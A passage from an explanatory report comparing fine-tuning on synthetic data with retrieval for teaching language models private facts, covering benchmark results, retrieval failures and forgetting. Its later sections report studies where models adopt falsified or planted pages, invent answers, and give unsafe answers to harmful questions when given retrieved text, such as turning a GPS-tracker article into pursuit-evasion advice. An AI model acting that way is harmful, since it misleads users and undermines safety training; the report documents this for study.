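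| Training text | SimpleWikiQA (obscure Wikipedia facts) | FinanceBench (company filings) |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 7.4 | 6.0 |
| Original documents, repeated | 15.9 | 10.5 |
| Paraphrases | 25.7 | 17.6 |
| Question-answer pairs | 47.9 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading | 63.3 | 26.8 |
| No further training, correct document in context | 65.9 | 44.4 |

A version of Active Reading in which the model was told what kind of test to expect scored 66% on the Wikipedia questions, matching a model given the right document in its context. This comparison favors training, because the model given the document was small and not instruction-tuned. Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 90.6% with the same documents. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which Llama had certainly seen in pretraining, so Active Reading may have worked partly by making stored facts easier to recall. On the financial filings, where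 many questions need calculation or reasoning, training remained far behind supplying the document.

### Learning from a copy that has the document

Supervised fine-tuning on generated answers treats each word of the answer as the only correct one, although there are many good ways to state a torque limit. Kujanpää, Marttinen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation*, avoided this with a method called prompt distillation. They used two copies of the same model. The teacher has the document in its context and its weights stay fixed. The student gets only the question, and training adjusts a LoRA so that the student's probabilities match the teacher's. For a document c, a question q and an answer with N tokens a₁, …, a_N, the loss is

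L = (1/N) Σᵢ Σᵥ P(v | c, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) · log [ P(v | c, q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) / S(v | q, a₁, …, aᵢ₋₁) ].

P is the teacher's probability for the token v, S is the student's, and the sum over v covers the whole vocabulary. The loss is zero when the two agree. Suppose the answer has reached "The limit is". The teacher, with the manual in its context, gives "40" a probability of 0.95, and the student gives it 0.02. This position contributes about 3.5 to the loss before averaging. At "newton-metres", both copies already agree, so the loss is close to zero and training changes little. The student therefore has to learn how the document affects the answer, and the loss doesn't push it to change the rest of its behaviour.

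Kujanpää and colleagues tested the method on four collections of about 200 documents each, with 1,000 questions per collection. These are the percentages for Llama 3 8B.

| Method | Amazon reviews | Wikipedia | *New York Times* | Reddit | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9 | 89.5 | 87.5 | 69.8 | 80.7 |
| Prompt distillation | 86.1 | 94.4 | 93.6 | 79.5 | 88.4 |
| Prompt distillation, more training data | 89.4 | 96.2 | 95.9 | 80.3 | 90.5 |
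| Retrieval, seven documents | 86.3 | 95.6 | 96.3 | 78.6 | 89.2 |

With more training data, the fine-tuned model beat retrieval on three of the four collections. Using the larger Llama 3 70B as the teacher gave worse results than using the 8-billion-weight copy on three of the four, probably because some of the student's training went into imitating a different style of answer.

Even the standard version of the training was dense, though, with 30 training questions for each test question, or about 150 for every document of perhaps 1,700 tokens. The test questions came from a separate source, but with so many training questions, most of the facts in a document would have come up in training at least once. That is a sensible way to train on a short manual, but the results are weaker evidence about a collection of a million documents.

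### Mixing questions with documents

By early 2026 there were several methods for generating synthetic training text, but their inventors had tested them under different conditions. Han and colleagues compared four of them on the QuALITY texts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct: rephrasing, EntiGraph, Active Reading, and question-answer pairs with a short explanation in each answer. They generated the text with Llama models of 8 billion and 70 billion weights and trained on up to 700 million synthetic tokens.

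When a small model wrote the training data, question-answer pairs worked better than the three kinds of document for the same number of tokens. Using a larger model to write the data made almost no difference to the question-answer pairs (0.1% at 88 million tokens) but improved the documents by an average of 4.5%, which closed most of the gap. All four recipes then levelled off, and even with the larger model and far more text, they ended 4.6% below retrieval. Han and colleagues report gains and losses relative to the other method's score. Retrieval scored 65.3%, so these older recipes reached roughly 62.3%, about 3 percentage points lower.

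The researchers suspected that documents supply the facts, while question-answer pairs mostly teach a model how to recall facts and reason from them, a skill that ought to carry over from one subject to another. To test this, they trained a model on documents about the QuALITY stories together with question-answer pairs about an unrelated set of medical records. It did better on QuALITY than a model trained on the QuALITY documents alone. Question-answer pairs about the stories themselves worked better still, so they also taught the model some facts.

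The researchers found further support for this when they compared the directions in which different pieces of training text would push a model's weights. Question-answer pairs from two unrelated subjects pushed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of at least 0.94 on a scale where 1 means identical. The similarity between questions and documents about the same subject was 0.26 or less. Mixing different kinds of document, by contrast, had hardly helped.

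Synthetic Mixed Training therefore combines question-answer pairs and Active Reading documents in equal shares. The name refers to the mixed training of Allen-Zhu and Li, in which questions about some people taught a model to answer questions about others. The mixture's score kept rising with more data, matching retrieval at about 350 million tokens and reaching 67.0% at 700 million, 1.7 points above retrieval (a relative gain of 2.6%).

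The last step dealt with repetition. A model that rewrites the same story hundreds of times keeps returning to the same topics, even when the style changes. Han and colleagues therefore told the model to focus on a different question about the story each time, a method they call Focal Rewriting. It made the documents more varied, and the advantage grew once the synthetic text exceeded about 100 times the original. The final score was 68.2%, a relative gain of 4.4% over retrieval.

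They then repeated the method with a second model and two more tests, LongHealth (questions on 400 long medical documents) and FinanceBench. The trained models answered without any documents.

| Test | Model | Retrieval | Trained model | Difference in points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 68.2% | +2.9 | +4.4% |
| QuALITY | Qwen3 8B | 69.2% | 70.1% | +0.9 | +1.3% |
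| LongHealth | Llama 3.1 8B | 70.0% | 71.2% | +1.2 | +1.7% |
| LongHealth | Qwen3 8B | 73.7% | 76.7% | +3.0 | +4.1% |
| FinanceBench | Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 52.6% | +4.6 | +9.6% |
| FinanceBench | Qwen3 8B | 58.8% | 55.5% | −3.3 | −5.6% |

The trained models beat retrieval in five of the six settings. The average relative gain was 2.6%, or about one and a half percentage points, and all six models did better still when they also received the retrieved passages. The QuALITY result for Llama is the most reliable, since a gain of 2.9 points on 4,609 questions means about 130 more correct answers. LongHealth has only 400 questions and FinanceBench only 150. The largest gain in the table, 4.6 points on FinanceBench, is a difference of about seven questions, and the one loss is a difference of five.

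### How strong the retrieval system was

The study used a good, conventional retrieval system. An embedding model with 8 billion weights fetched the 128 best passages for each question, and a second model of the same size reordered them and kept eight. The original model, without the synthetic training, then answered from those eight passages. This setup is considerably better than the single search used in some earlier studies, so a weak retriever doesn't explain the result.

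Han and colleagues did not compare fine-tuning with stronger alternatives such as letting a model search repeatedly or placing the whole document in the context. The QuALITY stories average about 6,000 tokens, so they would fit easily. Many of the questions concern a story as a whole, and eight extracts can miss information spread across it, whereas training on hundreds of versions of the story covers every part. In the Amazon experiments by Rakotonirina and colleagues, placing the correct document in the context beat fine-tuning by about nine points on average. A retriever that found the right story and supplied all of it might well have kept its lead here too.

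The comparison also slightly favored fine-tuning. For each amount of data, the researchers trained at more than one learning rate and reported the better result, but they don't describe a similar search over the retrieval system's settings. With margins of one to three points, this could matter, although it would be surprising if it explained the whole gain on QuALITY.

### The price in tokens

The 265 QuALITY documents total 1.6 million tokens, or about 6,000 each. Han and colleagues trained four Qwen3 models of different sizes and estimated how much synthetic text each would need to match retrieval.

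| Model size (weights) | Multiple of the original text | Synthetic tokens needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 813 | 1.3 billion |
| 4 billion | 177 | about 280 million |
| 8 billion | 142 | about 230 million |
| 14 billion | 102 | about 160 million |

Larger models need less data, probably because they have more room to store facts. But all four figures are extrapolations. In this experiment the researchers trained on no more than 88 million tokens, about 55 times the original text, and extended the fitted lines from there. The smallest model's line reaches 813 times the original text, almost 15 times the largest amount tested. The older recipes levelled off with enough data, and a small model could do the same before that point.

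The computation is cheaper than these numbers suggest. Han and colleagues estimate it as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND,

where M is the number of weights in the model that writes the text, N the number in the model that trains on it, and D the number of synthetic tokens. For their most expensive run, M is 70 billion, N is 8 billion and D is 700 million. Writing the text takes 9.8 × 10¹⁹ operations and training takes 3.4 × 10¹⁹. On a single Nvidia H100 chip at its full rated speed, that would be 18.5 hours.

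In practice it would take much longer. Chips rarely run near their rated speed when they generate text, and the formula leaves out the time needed to read the source document before generating each new text. It also counts only one pass through the data, and the researchers made two. Even at ten times the estimate, the job would keep one chip busy for about eight days, which is practical for a company with a few hundred documents. If the same multiple holds for a collection as small as the pump manual, its roughly 25,000 tokens would require about 3.6 million synthetic tokens for an 8-billion-weight model.

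### Do elaborate recipes matter?

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, argue that most of the complexity in these methods is unnecessary. They wrote seven fixed instructions, drawing on research into how people study. The instructions ask a model for an explanation of a text's key concepts, an outline in the form of a mind map, the text's implications, difficult question-answer pairs, a case study, a discussion between two readers, and an explanation by a teacher. A model applies each instruction to the source text repeatedly until there is enough data.

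One of their tests used 200 passages from SQuAD, a set of questions on Wikipedia articles, and expanded them 4,000-fold to 120 million tokens. Another repeated the QuALITY experiment of Yang, Band and colleagues with the same 455 million tokens. These are the accuracies without the passages.

| Method | SQuAD, Qwen2.5 7B | QuALITY, Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 31.3% | 39.3% |
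| Rephrasing | 86.9% | not tested |
| Question-answer pairs | 89.6% | 52.3% |
| EntiGraph | not tested | 56.2% |
| Active Reading | 90.3% | 51.8% |
| SEAL | 74.2% | not tested |
| SPA | 91.3% | 57.0% |

The same Qwen model scored 91.4% when it always had the right SQuAD passage in its context, so the trained model had caught up with it. Plain rephrasing came within five points of that score at this scale. The differences between the leading methods are small. SPA beat Active Reading on SQuAD by about ten questions out of 974, so it is fairer to call SPA as good as Active Reading than better.

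For QuALITY, Tang, Wang and colleagues generated their text with gpt-oss-120b, an open model that costs about a fiftieth as much to use as GPT-4 Turbo, which EntiGraph used. They did not test retrieval on QuALITY. If EntiGraph achieved 80% of retrieval's gain, SPA probably fell short of retrieval too, since it scored less than a point higher than EntiGraph.

SEAL is the clear exception in the table. It uses reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the data, with a reward based on how well a second model answers questions after training on that data. It did best with very little synthetic text. As the amount grew, its gains tapered off, and Tang, Wang and colleagues found that its output had become highly repetitive. The reward had favoured the few forms of text that worked well in small amounts.

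The result fits with Synthetic Mixed Training better than it first appears to, because SPA's instructions already combine question-answer pairs with several kinds of document and produce varied text without a separate planning stage. Both studies found that variety helps gains continue as the data grows, but they disagree about individual recipes. Lin and colleagues found Active Reading much better than question-answer pairs on Wikipedia facts, while Han and colleagues found the pairs better when the small model wrote the data. Han and colleagues suspect that the explanations in their answers made the difference, since answers without them worked poorly. A ranking of recipes from one experiment may therefore not hold in another.

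Data quality matters even when quantity is fixed. In *AutoDataBench*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write training examples for Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose base version had read only English text from before 1931. The test covered 1,000 facts from the 1930s to the 2020s, so the model could not have learned them in pretraining. Each agent could submit at most 10,000 examples at a time, and the model was trained on them with a form of prompt distillation. Talkie scored 39.1% on multiple-choice questions before training and 48.4% after training on data that human experts had selected by fixed rules. With data from the best agent, which ran on Kimi-3, it averaged 60.6%. In that agent's most successful run, the score rose from 58.9% to 61.5% when the agent switched from ten different questions per source to five questions plus paraphrases of each. The study has no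 retrieval baseline, so it does not show whether the trained model would have matched a search of the same Wikipedia pages.

### Larger collections

Fine-tuning's successes against retrieval all come from collections of a few hundred to about 1,400 documents. When Lin and colleagues added 4 times and then 16 times as many Wikipedia articles to the training set, still less than 2% of Wikipedia, accuracy on the original questions dropped substantially. They recovered the loss by using a much higher learning rate and a larger share of ordinary pretraining text to protect existing skills. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a trillion synthetic tokens covering all six million articles, or about 170,000 tokens per article. It answered factual questions better than Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

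With less text per article, the gains are much smaller. Li, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling LLM Knowledge Boundaries via Distribution-Optimized Synthesis*, also started from Wikipedia but trained on one to five billion tokens, at most a two-hundredth of that amount. The average score of a 4-billion-weight model on six tests of factual knowledge rose from 16.1% to 22.8%. Spreading the questions more evenly over different subjects worked better than random selection, since text too concentrated on a few subjects made the results worse. A retrieval index for the same articles needs only one embedding per passage, however many ways people may later ask about it.

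## How does retrieval fail?

Using one embedding per passage takes little compute and storage, but it also causes the earliest failures, because a single list of numbers has to match every question the passage could answer. Keyword search can miss a passage that uses different words from the question. If a technician asks how tight the housing screws should be, the question shares no important words with "torque limit for the casing bolts".

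Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, compared embedding and keyword search on a very simple task. They wrote 50,000 short documents, each listing an invented person's likes, and 1,000 questions such as "Who likes apples?" Two documents answered each question. The embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right documents into their top 100 results. BM25, a standard keyword method that gives more weight to rare words, came close to a perfect score. When the researchers substituted synonyms in a 46-document version, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and that of a Qwen3 embedding model by 38.9%.

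Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose that all vectors have length 1 and d numbers, and that every possible set of k documents out of n should be the top result for some question, with dot products at least 2γ higher than those of all other documents. Weller and colleagues proved that this requires

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)ᵈ,

where C(n, k) is the number of such sets. Questions with different top results need vectors at least 2γ apart, and only a limited number of points that far apart fit on a sphere. With γ = 0.1 and a million documents, covering every set of 100 takes at least 425 numbers per vector, and covering every set of 1,000 takes at least 3,296. Most web-scale search systems use fewer than 1,000.

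The proof matters most for questions that combine arbitrary conditions, and few questions about a pump manual do that. It also doesn't fully explain the test results. When the researchers fitted vectors directly to the answers, vectors of 12 numbers were enough to solve the 46-document task, yet real models with much longer vectors still failed it. Another likely cause is that a single vector has to represent many unrelated facts from a document. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), the dominant themes of a long text dilute its details in the vector.

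Shorter passages reduce this problem, but the results then depend on where the text is split. *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared ways of splitting documents in several subjects. When passages were cut at a fixed number of characters, the top result was relevant only 2% to 3% of the time. Methods that split according to content did significantly better. Larger embedding models scored higher overall but still suffered from poor splits. Many systems let neighbouring passages overlap, which makes them less likely to cut a fact in half (*Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Chunk Filtering*, 2026).

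### Evidence spread over several passages

Some questions need more than one passage. A technician might ask which wrench to use on the casing of a particular pump, and the answer could depend on a parts list, the table of torque limits and a tool catalogue. If the retriever finds each passage with probability 0.8, independently of the others, it finds all three with probability

0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512.

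The system therefore has all the evidence for only about half of such questions. To raise that to 90%, the retriever would need to find each passage about 96.5% of the time.

In practice, a later search often depends on the answer to an earlier one. In *Diagnosing the Fact-Grounding Gap in Multi-Hop Question Answering*, Mo, Mo and Zhu (2026) measured the effect on MuSiQue, whose questions each combine two to four simpler ones. Their system used GPT-4.1-mini to work out the steps and fetched three passages by keyword at each one. The passages contained the necessary fact for 68.5% of first steps, 43.7% of second steps, 30.7% of third steps and 18.5% of fourth steps. Only the longest questions have a fourth step, so part of the decline may reflect harder questions.

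Better search helps. In its first stage, *SHREK* (2026), a system that searches a graph of linked facts, found every passage needed to answer 68.4% of 500 MuSiQue questions. When Mo and colleagues fetched 20 candidates at each step and used a second model to pick the best, the share of correct final answers rose from 51.8% to 60.9%.

Retrieving the right passage does not always supply the needed fact. At 27.3% of the steps, Mo and colleagues' system retrieved the passage that the dataset marks as correct, but a judge model could not find the needed fact in it. This was almost as common as missing the passage altogether (30.7%). Most of these failures remained when the researchers switched from keyword search to embeddings. The judge was somewhat stricter than human raters, so the true share is probably a little lower.

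### Answers without enough evidence

A model that gets no useful passage should decline to answer. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a definitive and plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true. A passage with last year's torque limit would count as sufficient even if the limit has since changed. They used Gemini 1.5 Pro to judge sufficiency, after finding that it agreed with human labels 93% of the time. It rated the context insufficient for 55.4% of their MuSiQue questions, even though the dataset supplies 20 snippets with each one.

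Retrieval made the models less likely to decline to answer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's barely changed (34.4% to 31.2%). Many of the new answers were correct, but when the context was insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Blocking every answer when the context is insufficient would be too strict, because the models still got 35% to 62% of those questions right, partly from knowledge in their weights. Joren and colleagues had more success when they combined the sufficiency rating with the model's own confidence, which raised accuracy on the questions the system answered by up to 10%.

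Models newer than those of 2024 still invent answers when the documents don't contain one. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on documents generated from a database, and included questions that the documents don't answer. With 32,000 tokens of documents, the best model invented answers to 1.19% of these questions. At 200,000 tokens, all 11 models that could take that much text invented answers more than 10% of the time.

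### The right passage among irrelevant text

Fetching more passages makes the context more likely to include the right one, but it also adds irrelevant text. This is one reason no single number of passages worked best in the Microsoft experiments.

The content of the extra text matters more than its length. In *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, Liu (2026) hid a piece of evidence in long inputs and asked small models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, to find it. With neutral filler, accuracy stayed between 97% and 100%, even at 32,000 tokens on one model. When Liu replaced the filler with statements in the same format as the evidence, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%. This is a problem for retrieval, which selects passages because they resemble the question. A search for the casing bolts' limits will also bring up the limits for the flange bolts and the motor bolts.

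Neutral filler can reduce the accuracy of larger models too, when the task is harder than looking up one fact. *Distractor-Aware Truncation* (Arjmandi, 2026) used a test that scatters simple statements about people, objects and rooms through the text of old books. Some questions require combining two or three of the statements. Arjmandi cut the context to a quarter of its length while keeping every relevant sentence.

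| Model | Correct with the full context | Correct with a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.6% | 27.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% | 42.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 72.5% | 73.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 95.0% |

The two weaker models clearly improved, while the changes for the two stronger ones could have been due to chance. Shortening the context only helps if the answer stays in it. When Arjmandi cut the same amount from the middle without checking what it contained, GPT-5.5's score dropped from 92.1% to 30.8%.

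In other tests, longer contexts lowered accuracy for some 2026 models but not others. In *GraphNIAH* (2026), which tests reasoning over real-world graphs, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38% to 44% at every length from 200,000 to 922,000 tokens. Gemini 3.8 Flash fell from 71% to 60%, but the drop was not statistically significant. In *General Decision Models* (2026), the open models DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GLM-5.3 lost accuracy as contexts grew, and they used evidence near the middle least. In *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), several leading models did well on the basic versions of 128,000-token tasks, but their scores fell sharply as the tasks got harder.

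### When the passage and the weights disagree

A model may already have an answer in its weights that differs from the one in the retrieved passage. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, sports records and news. For each question, the model received either the correct document or a copy with an altered answer.

Models were much more likely to adopt a document's wrong answer than to keep their own wrong answer when the document was right. When its own answer was correct and the document's was wrong, GPT-4o switched to the document's answer 61% of the time, and Claude 3 Opus switched 31% of the time. When the document was right and the model was wrong, each model kept its own answer about 4% of the time.

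Across the subjects, models were less likely to adopt an answer the further it was from the truth, and more likely to adopt one when they were less sure of their own. When asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which is 30 milligrams, GPT-4o accepted an altered figure of 45, but when the figure was 300 it gave its own answer of 20, which was also wrong. A model would probably accept a misprinted torque limit of 45 newton-metres, because the figure is plausible and the model has no firm answer of its own.

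Small models can make the opposite mistake and fail to use a good passage. Pandey found that, besides giving the irrelevant answers described earlier, a model with 7 billion weights declined to answer in 24% of its failures, although the passage contained the answer.

Telling a model to always trust the passage, or always trust its weights, can't solve the problem. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) points out that models know a lot about popular subjects and little about obscure ones, so the better source changes from question to question. Another approach is to prompt the model to compare both sources. In *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash had to give the passage's answer and its own, then resolve any conflict. It was right on 70% to 88% of questions with misleading passages, depending on the kind of error. This method clearly beat the others on swapped names and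 logical contradictions, but not on shifted dates. It can't help much with a private manual, because the model has nothing to compare the passage with.

### Outdated, contradictory and planted documents

Documents can also contradict each other. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge*, Hu, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied this with 144 questions whose answers change over time, such as who holds a record. They gave the models the correct pages along with different kinds of misleading ones, and kept the amount of text roughly equal. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

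| Pages in the context | GPT-5.4 mini | Qwen3.8 27B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct pages only | 70.8 | 70.1 |
| With outdated pages | 64.6 | 63.9 |
| With outdated pages and pages that answer a slightly different question | 55.6 | 61.8 |
| With falsified pages as well, web addresses visible | 43.1 | 43.1 |
| With falsified pages as well, web addresses hidden | 34.0 | 34.7 |

Outdated pages did the least damage, because a model can often succeed by choosing the newest page. The falsified pages included old pages with new dates and copies of correct pages with a changed name. The models judged pages largely by their dates and sources. Swapping the dates of correct and outdated pages lowered accuracy by 7.3 points, and swapping the web domains of correct and falsified pages lowered it by 23.6 points.

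The pump manufacturer could create the same problem by accident. If someone scans the old manual and uploads it this year, the index will contain the 40 newton-metre limit with a newer date than the correct limit of 35.

When a model checked each page for relevance and reliability before answering, GPT-5.4 mini's score with falsified pages rose from 43.1% to 57.6% with visible addresses and from 34.0% to 43.1% with hidden addresses. Both improved scores are still well below the score with correct pages only. The researchers left larger models out of this experiment because of the cost, and a stronger model might do better. They also produced the falsified pages automatically and can't rule out that this made some questions impossible to answer.

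### What repeated search changes

An agent that searches repeatedly can recover from a bad first search, but it can also lose track of what it needs. *Beyond Retrieval Failure* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about who married the publisher of *The North Star*, an abolitionist newspaper. An agent may settle on William Cooper Nell, who only wrote for the paper, and use up its searches on Nell's marriage. The index contains passages about Frederick Douglass, the real publisher, but the agent never searches for them.

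Wei and colleagues compared an existing search agent with one that keeps a checklist of unanswered sub-questions. Both ran on GPT-4o mini with the same retriever and documents. Over 1,000 MuSiQue questions, the checklist reduced wrong answers with a necessary passage missing from 382 to 234, so the retriever could have found many of those passages for the existing agent too. But the total number of wrong answers fell only from 551 to 533. The checklist agent more often gave up or answered before it had enough evidence.

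In stronger systems, too, most failures now come after the search. When Hu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro search the web for their 144 questions, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 48.6% to 70.1% and Gemini's from 34.0% to 64.6%. To diagnose the remaining errors, the researchers checked whether the search had found the evidence, then reran the models both with only the correct pages and with distracting pages added. Of GPT-5.4's failures, 88.9% involved a mistake in using the evidence and 27.8% a mistake in searching for it. For Gemini, the figures were 100% and 23.1%. Some failures involved both, and the percentages are based on only a few dozen wrong answers per model.

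The search tool still matters a lot. With two outside search services instead of OpenAI's own, GPT-5.4 scored 41.0% and 36.1%, both lower than its score with no search. Agents also read far more text than a single search returns, which gives misleading pages more chances to enter the context. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, processed about 213,000 input tokens per question.

Questions that require combining evidence remain harder even when agents can search repeatedly. In *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (2026), the share of relevant facts that agents found was 20 percentage points lower for questions that required several pieces of a patient's history than for simple ones. The gap was 14 points for BM25 and 13 for embedding search.

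### Harmful requests

Retrieved text can also make a model more likely to answer harmful questions unsafely. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025), a Bloomberg study, tested 11 models on 5,592 harmful questions, with and without five paragraphs from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave markedly more unsafe answers with the paragraphs. For Llama 3 8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% to 9.2%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet remained the safest model.

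Harmful paragraphs explain only a small part of the increase in unsafe answers. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five retrieved paragraphs contained a harmful answer, and 81.8% of Llama 3 8B's unsafe answers came from harmless paragraphs. One model turned a text about police using GPS trackers into advice on evading pursuit. Others added harmful details from their weights, despite a prompt to use only the documents. An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't take effect because a request to summarise sources differs too much from the training examples.

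Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, tested the explanation more directly by choosing which documents the models received. They put 346 harmful questions to five open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. All five gave the most unsafe answers when a document contained the harmful information. With such documents, Ministral 3 8B answered correctly 90.7% of the time, up from 26.0% without documents. When the documents were on the same topic but lacked the answer, three models were about as safe as without documents or safer, while Phi-4 and Qwen 2.5 were less safe. Random harmless documents led to the fewest unsafe answers, so extra length alone doesn't explain the Bloomberg result.

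Neither study covers the leading commercial models of 2026. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because the questions would have violated the providers' terms of service.

These changes in behaviour last only as long as the passages are in the context. Retrieval doesn't change the weights, so Llama 3 8B goes back to refusing nearly all the harmful questions once the Wikipedia paragraphs are removed. Similarly, deleting a faulty passage from the pump manufacturer's index removes the wrong torque limit without affecting the model's other knowledge. But checking the model's refusals without documents in the prompt doesn't test the system that the manufacturer's technicians will use.

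## What does a model forget when it learns new facts, and why?

Fine-tuning on the pump manual changes the same weights that hold everything else the model knows, so it can damage knowledge that has nothing to do with pumps. McCloskey and Cohen drew attention to this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, in 1989, in small neural networks that psychologists used as models of human memory. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks* (French, 1999) describes one of their experiments, in which a network learned sums that add one, then lost them when it learned sums that add two. People who memorise a second list of word pairs forget the first list gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen imitated such an experiment, the network again forgot abruptly. Ratcliff soon found the same problem in networks of several types and sizes.

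### Facts, skills and admitting ignorance

When a language model learns new facts, it can forget old ones and give wrong answers to questions it used to get right. Researchers count these answers as hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The model can also lose general skills such as arithmetic, which lowers its scores on broad tests, and it can become less likely to say when it does not know something.

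A model fine-tuned on new facts can almost completely lose the habit of admitting what it doesn't know. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *SEAT*, asked Llama 3 8B whose death Kevin Farrell announced on 21 April 2025. The answer is Pope Francis, who died after the model's training data ended, and the model replied that it was not aware of any such announcement. They then fine-tuned it on an unrelated set of invented facts and asked again. After full fine-tuning, the model answered "The death of a 14-year-old boy." After LoRA fine-tuning, it named Ringo Starr.

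Shen and colleagues repeated the test with Qwen2.5 7B and with three sets of new facts, which both models learned almost perfectly. Human judges then read the models' replies to questions the models had no way of answering. After full fine-tuning, neither model ever replied that it didn't know. After LoRA, they did so on 0% to 15% of the questions, depending on the model and the facts. A technician who asks about a pump that the manual doesn't cover could therefore get an invented torque limit.

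### Learning facts the model did not know

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) linked the loss of old facts to the new facts in the training data in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* They used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

The researchers first had to find out which answers the model already knew. They asked it each question with ten different sets of four worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 more drawn at random according to its probabilities, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four levels by how well the model knew the answers, a scheme they call SliCK.

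| Level | Rule | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | The most probable answer is right with all ten sets | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? |
| MaybeKnown | The most probable answer is right with some sets | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? |
| WeaklyKnown | The most probable answer is never right, but some random answers are | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? |
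| Unknown | None of the answers is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? |

Next they built training sets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from its pretraining. It learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. The best time to stop training was after five to ten passes through the data, when the model had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones, and the unknown examples had done almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model reproduced every training answer, and the more unknown facts it had learned, the worse it did on the test.

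A straight line fits the results well:

accuracy ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 K − 8.3 U.

K is the number of known examples the model has learned, divided by the size of the training set, and U is the same fraction for unknown examples. If half of the training set is unknown, learning that half should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. Measured accuracy also fell by 4.2 points, from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% at the fiftieth pass.

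Accuracy fell much more on well-known facts than on average, because the average includes many questions the model did not know to begin with. A model trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the HighlyKnown test questions correctly at its best stopping point and 55.8% after 50 passes. A model trained only on HighlyKnown facts stayed above 98%.

Accuracy also fell, though less steeply, on seven types of fact that Gekhman and colleagues had kept out of training. They concluded that the model had learned to answer questions without knowing the answers. When they replaced the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", the model answered 58.7% of the test questions at the best stopping point, and 61.8% of those answers were correct. After 50 passes through the training data, it answered slightly fewer questions with the same accuracy. However, a model that can decline difficult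 questions will naturally do better on the ones it answers.

### Separating new facts from fine-tuning itself

Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models, mainly Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. They trained it on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts of four kinds, such as which country a place is in. To measure forgetting, they kept other HighlyKnown facts out of training.

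Within one or two passes, the model learned the question format, and its accuracy on the held-out facts reached 93%. As it began to learn the unknown facts, accuracy fell to 78%. When the researchers left the unknown facts out of the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%, so learning new facts caused the loss. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B showed the same pattern, with a gap of 11 to 12 points. Accuracy fell more on facts the models knew less securely. On held-out MaybeKnown facts, the smallest model's accuracy fell from about 64% to 43%.

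Each layer of these models has an attention part, which brings information from earlier tokens to the current one, and a feed-forward part, which then processes each position separately. Kaplan and colleagues trained one part at a time on the 1.5-billion-weight model.

| Weights trained | Unknown facts learned | Accuracy on known facts in training | Accuracy on held-out known facts |
|---|---|---|---|
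| Attention only | 1.0% | 94.6% | 93.1% |
| Feed-forward only | 94.1% | 99.7% | 78.2% |
| All | 94.6% | 99.0% | 78.0% |
| All, without unknown facts in the data | n/a | 99.9% | 95.8% |

Training only the attention weights taught the model how to answer but kept it from learning the new facts or forgetting old ones. To get this result on the two larger models, the researchers had to train only one of the attention matrices. Freezing weights this way suits a company that wants to change a model's style, but not one that wants to teach it the torque limit, because the model would not learn the number.

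### Self-distillation

To keep old facts while the model learns new ones, Kaplan and colleagues used self-distillation, which penalises the model for drifting away from an earlier copy of itself. They trained the model on the known facts for one pass, so that it picked up the question format, and froze a copy as the teacher. The student then trained on known and unknown facts together with the loss

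L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ · L_distill(θ),

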